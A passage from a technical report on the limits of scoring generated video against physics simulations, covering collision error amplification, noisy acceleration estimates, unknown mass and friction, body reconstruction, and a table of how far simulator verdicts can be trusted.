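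Good results on slow motion did not carry over to fast motion. Isaac Sim had one of the lowest errors for stretched satin but by far the highest for flung satin. Foam needed 900 simulation steps per second to keep the simulation stable, five times as many as cloth or rigid objects, and its lowest errors were still about 10 or more.

Reference data are also scarce. *MoSA* (2026) used 12 cameras to film seven soft objects falling onto a platform. The true paths of points inside the objects were unknown, so only the resulting pictures could be compared, and an error inside an object might not show.

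*GAUGE* doesn't cover fluids. In a simulation that divides water into a three-dimensional grid, halving the spacing creates eight times as many cells and usually requires time steps half as long, so the computation increases about sixteenfold. A coarse grid loses thin sheets and droplets. The result also depends on viscosity and surface tension, which may not be apparent from a picture.

A litre of sand with grains half a millimetre wide contains about 9 million grains, and each one touches several others. Simulators therefore often treat sand as a continuous material, which can give a reasonable shape for a pile but not the path of each grain. Fracture depends on flaws too small to see, so two apparently identical glasses can break differently when dropped in the same way. For all these materials, broad checks are safer than a comparison with one simulation. For example, water should not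 gain volume as it pours, and the pieces of a broken glass should not contain more glass than the original.

### How collisions amplify small errors

Suppose a billiard ball should hit another of the same width D head-on, but its direction is wrong by a small angle δ. If the centres of the balls start a distance L apart, the moving ball arrives about L·δ to one side. This tilts the line between the centres at impact, and the second ball moves off along that line. Its direction is wrong by about

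(L/D − 1)·δ.

For balls 6.7 centimetres wide and 74 centimetres apart, each collision multiplies the error by 10. An initial error of 0.01 degrees becomes 0.1 degrees after one collision, 1 after two and 10 after three. A ball that is 10 degrees off would miss its target, passing 13 centimetres to one side. The formula gives an error of 100 degrees after four collisions, but it doesn't apply to angles that large, so this figure shows only that the prediction has failed. Making the initial measurement ten times more accurate would extend the prediction by only one collision.

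*RiCo* (2026) tested a physics simulator on real collisions on a billiard table, with balls 6.7 centimetres wide. The average position error was 6.5 centimetres after 50 frames, 14.8 after 75 and 18.3 after 100. The paper suggests camera errors in the starting positions were a major cause, and collisions could have amplified them.

Nearly simultaneous impacts are also hard to predict. According to *Impact-Aware Robotic Manipulation* (2024), when a robot makes contacts that should be simultaneous, vibration and slight differences in timing make the response unpredictable and different on each repetition. *RigidBench* (2026) nevertheless includes a falling object that hits a cluster of three others, and scores each generated clip against a single Bullet simulation. After the first few impacts, a correct clip could differ greatly from that simulation.

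### Noise in measured positions

A program can estimate acceleration from an object's position in three successive frames:

a = (x₊ − 2x₀ + x₋)/Δt²,

where x₋, x₀ and x₊ are the positions and Δt is the time between frames. If each position has an independent error with standard deviation s, the three errors combine to √(1² + 2² + 1²)·s, or 2.45s. Le and colleagues used clips with 16 frames per second, for which 1/Δt² is 256. An error of one pixel in position therefore gives an error of about 627 pixels per second squared in acceleration. If 200 pixels represent a metre, gravity is 1,962 pixels per second squared, so the error is 32% of gravity.

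Fitting a curve with constant acceleration to N frames reduces the error to

(s/Δt²)·√( 720 / (N(N² − 1)(N² − 4)) ).

| Frames fitted | Distance fallen from rest | Error in acceleration (pixels/s²) | Share of gravity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.08 m | 627 | 32% |
| 5 | 0.31 m | 137 | 7.0% |
| 7 | 0.69 m | 56 | 2.8% |
| 9 | 1.23 m | 29 | 1.5% |

The fit works better than averaging separate three-frame estimates. Over nine frames, averaging the seven estimates would leave an error of 3.7%.

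The curve should not extend across a bounce, because the acceleration changes there. At 16 frames per second, a ball that lands at 4.43 metres per second moves 28 centimetres between frames, so the impact usually happens between two frames. *TwinTrack* (2025) notes that the abrupt velocity changes in impacts also often cause motion blur. It is safer to fit one curve before the bounce and another after it, then find where they meet.

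Fitting more frames doesn't remove an error that follows a pattern. Suppose the tracker gradually includes more of the ball's shadow, and the position error grows with the square of time, reaching 4 pixels over nine frames. This adds 32 pixels per second squared to the measured acceleration, slightly more than the random error, and the curve still fits perfectly.

### Unknown scale, mass, friction and camera motion

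Wang and colleagues could convert pixels to metres because they knew the size of the object in each clip and kept it at a nearly constant distance from the camera. A generated ball has no known size. If a ball 48 pixels wide is a basketball 24 centimetres across, the scale is 200 pixels per metre. If it is a 12-centimetre toy, the scale is 400 pixels per metre, and the correct acceleration in pixels is twice as large.

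Unknown mass makes collisions harder to check. Suppose a ball slows from 2 metres per second to 1 when it hits a ball at rest, which moves off at 2. Momentum is conserved if the first ball is twice as heavy as the second. For any single head-on collision in which one ball loses speed and the other gains it, some mass ratio conserves momentum. Testing whether momentum is conserved therefore requires evidence about the masses, such as the balls' materials or a second collision between them.

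Friction allows a similar range of outcomes. A book that starts sliding at 2 metres per second stops after 1.02 metres if the friction coefficient is 0.2, and after 0.34 metres if it is 0.6. Both results are possible on an ordinary table.

Camera motion also changes an object's measured path. A program can subtract the movement of the background, but this removes all of the camera's effect only if the background and the object are equally far away, or if the camera rotates in place. If a camera slides sideways and a ball 2 metres away shifts by 40 pixels in the image, a wall 4 metres away shifts by 20, so subtracting the wall's movement leaves 20 pixels of false motion.

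### Bodies recovered from video

Programs that recover a human body from video can hide deformities because they fit a standard body to the picture. That body has two arms and two legs, so it cannot represent a third leg that appears for a few frames.

Smoothing can also hide sudden jumps. If a foot moves 30 centimetres from one frame to the next in a clip with 16 frames per second, its speed is 4.8 metres per second. Averaging positions over five frames spreads the jump across five frame intervals and reduces the speed to 0.96 metres per second, which is slower than a normal walk. A simulator that receives the smoothed motion cannot detect the jump.

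Reconstruction can also add errors that are not in the video. If the program places a person slightly too far from the camera, feet that touch the ground in the video may float above it or slide in the reconstruction.

The scores in *PhyMotion* mostly agreed with human raters, which suggests that its reconstructions keep many of the errors people notice, but the program could still reconstruct individual clips incorrectly. A developer could check each clip by projecting the recovered body back onto the video and comparing its outline with the person's. A poor match would mean that the physics score applies to a different motion from the one on screen. Such a clip should get little or no reward, because otherwise the generator could be rewarded for producing bodies that the program reconstructs incorrectly.

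### Scoring against a range of parameters

When a clip doesn't reveal friction, mass or restitution, a developer can run the simulator many times with different plausible values and score the clip against the closest result:

score = the highest value, over all parameter sets θ, of exp( −½ · average of (xₜ − x̂ₜ(θ))²/σₜ² ),

where xₜ is the measured position in frame t, x̂ₜ(θ) is the simulated position and σₜ is the uncertainty of the measurement. The score is 1 for a perfect match and falls towards 0 as the clip moves away from every simulation.

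In a single simulation with a friction coefficient of 0.4, the book that starts sliding at 2 metres per second stops after 0.51 metres. A clip in which it stops after 0.8 metres would therefore lose marks. If the check instead allows coefficients from 0.2 to 0.6, that clip is acceptable because it matches a coefficient of about 0.25. A clip in which the book slides for 3 metres is still wrong, since it would need a coefficient of 0.07.

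The same parameters have to fit the whole clip. Suppose someone pushes the book twice at the same speed on the same table, and it stops after 0.4 metres the first time and 1 metre the second. Each slide is possible on its own, but the first requires a friction coefficient of 0.51 and the second 0.20. Fitting the coefficient to each slide separately would miss the error.

The ranges should reflect how the simulator behaves as well as how materials do, because the best-fitting friction for Acosta and colleagues' cube differed so much between simulators. Varying the time step and contact settings, or using a second simulator, also helps. Zhou and colleagues similarly reran recorded robot attempts with one solver setting changed. They also reported that one controller's success rate ranged from 75.8% if every attempt with a suspicious contact counted as a failure to 98.5% if every one counted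 as a success. The developer can leave a clip out of training if whether it passes depends on such settings.

When objects collide repeatedly, the simulated paths eventually spread so far apart that almost any path is close to one of them. Scoring should stop at that point, apart from basic checks such as whether objects pass through each other. Allowing too wide a range for friction or other parameters causes a similar problem earlier. A generator could also learn to favour one end of a range, for instance by giving every surface high friction so that objects move less. Comparing the best-fitting values across many clips would reveal this.

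### How far to trust a simulator's verdict

The ratings in this table are judgements based on the tests and calculations above. They assume that the program has tracked the motion correctly.

| Phenomenon | Trust in the verdict | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Free fall or a throw | High if the scale is known | Size and distance of the object |
| Object standing on a flat floor | High unless it is close to tipping | Mass distribution, thin parts |
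| Sliding | High with known friction, otherwise moderate | Friction, especially near the point where sliding starts |
| One impact with little bounce | Moderate | Final face and position |
| Bouncing ball | Moderate for height, low for exact timing | Restitution |
| Person walking or jumping | Moderate | Body recovery, shape of the ground |
| Several collisions in a row | Low for exact paths after two or three | Amplified starting errors |
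| Newton's cradle | Low | Simultaneous contacts |
| Cloth | Moderate for slow stretching, low for sagging or fast motion | Stiffness, limits of the cloth model |
| Foam | Low for exact shape | Material model |
| Fluids and sand | Low for details, moderate for total volume | Cost, unknown material properties |
| Fracture | Low for the pattern of pieces | Invisible flaws |
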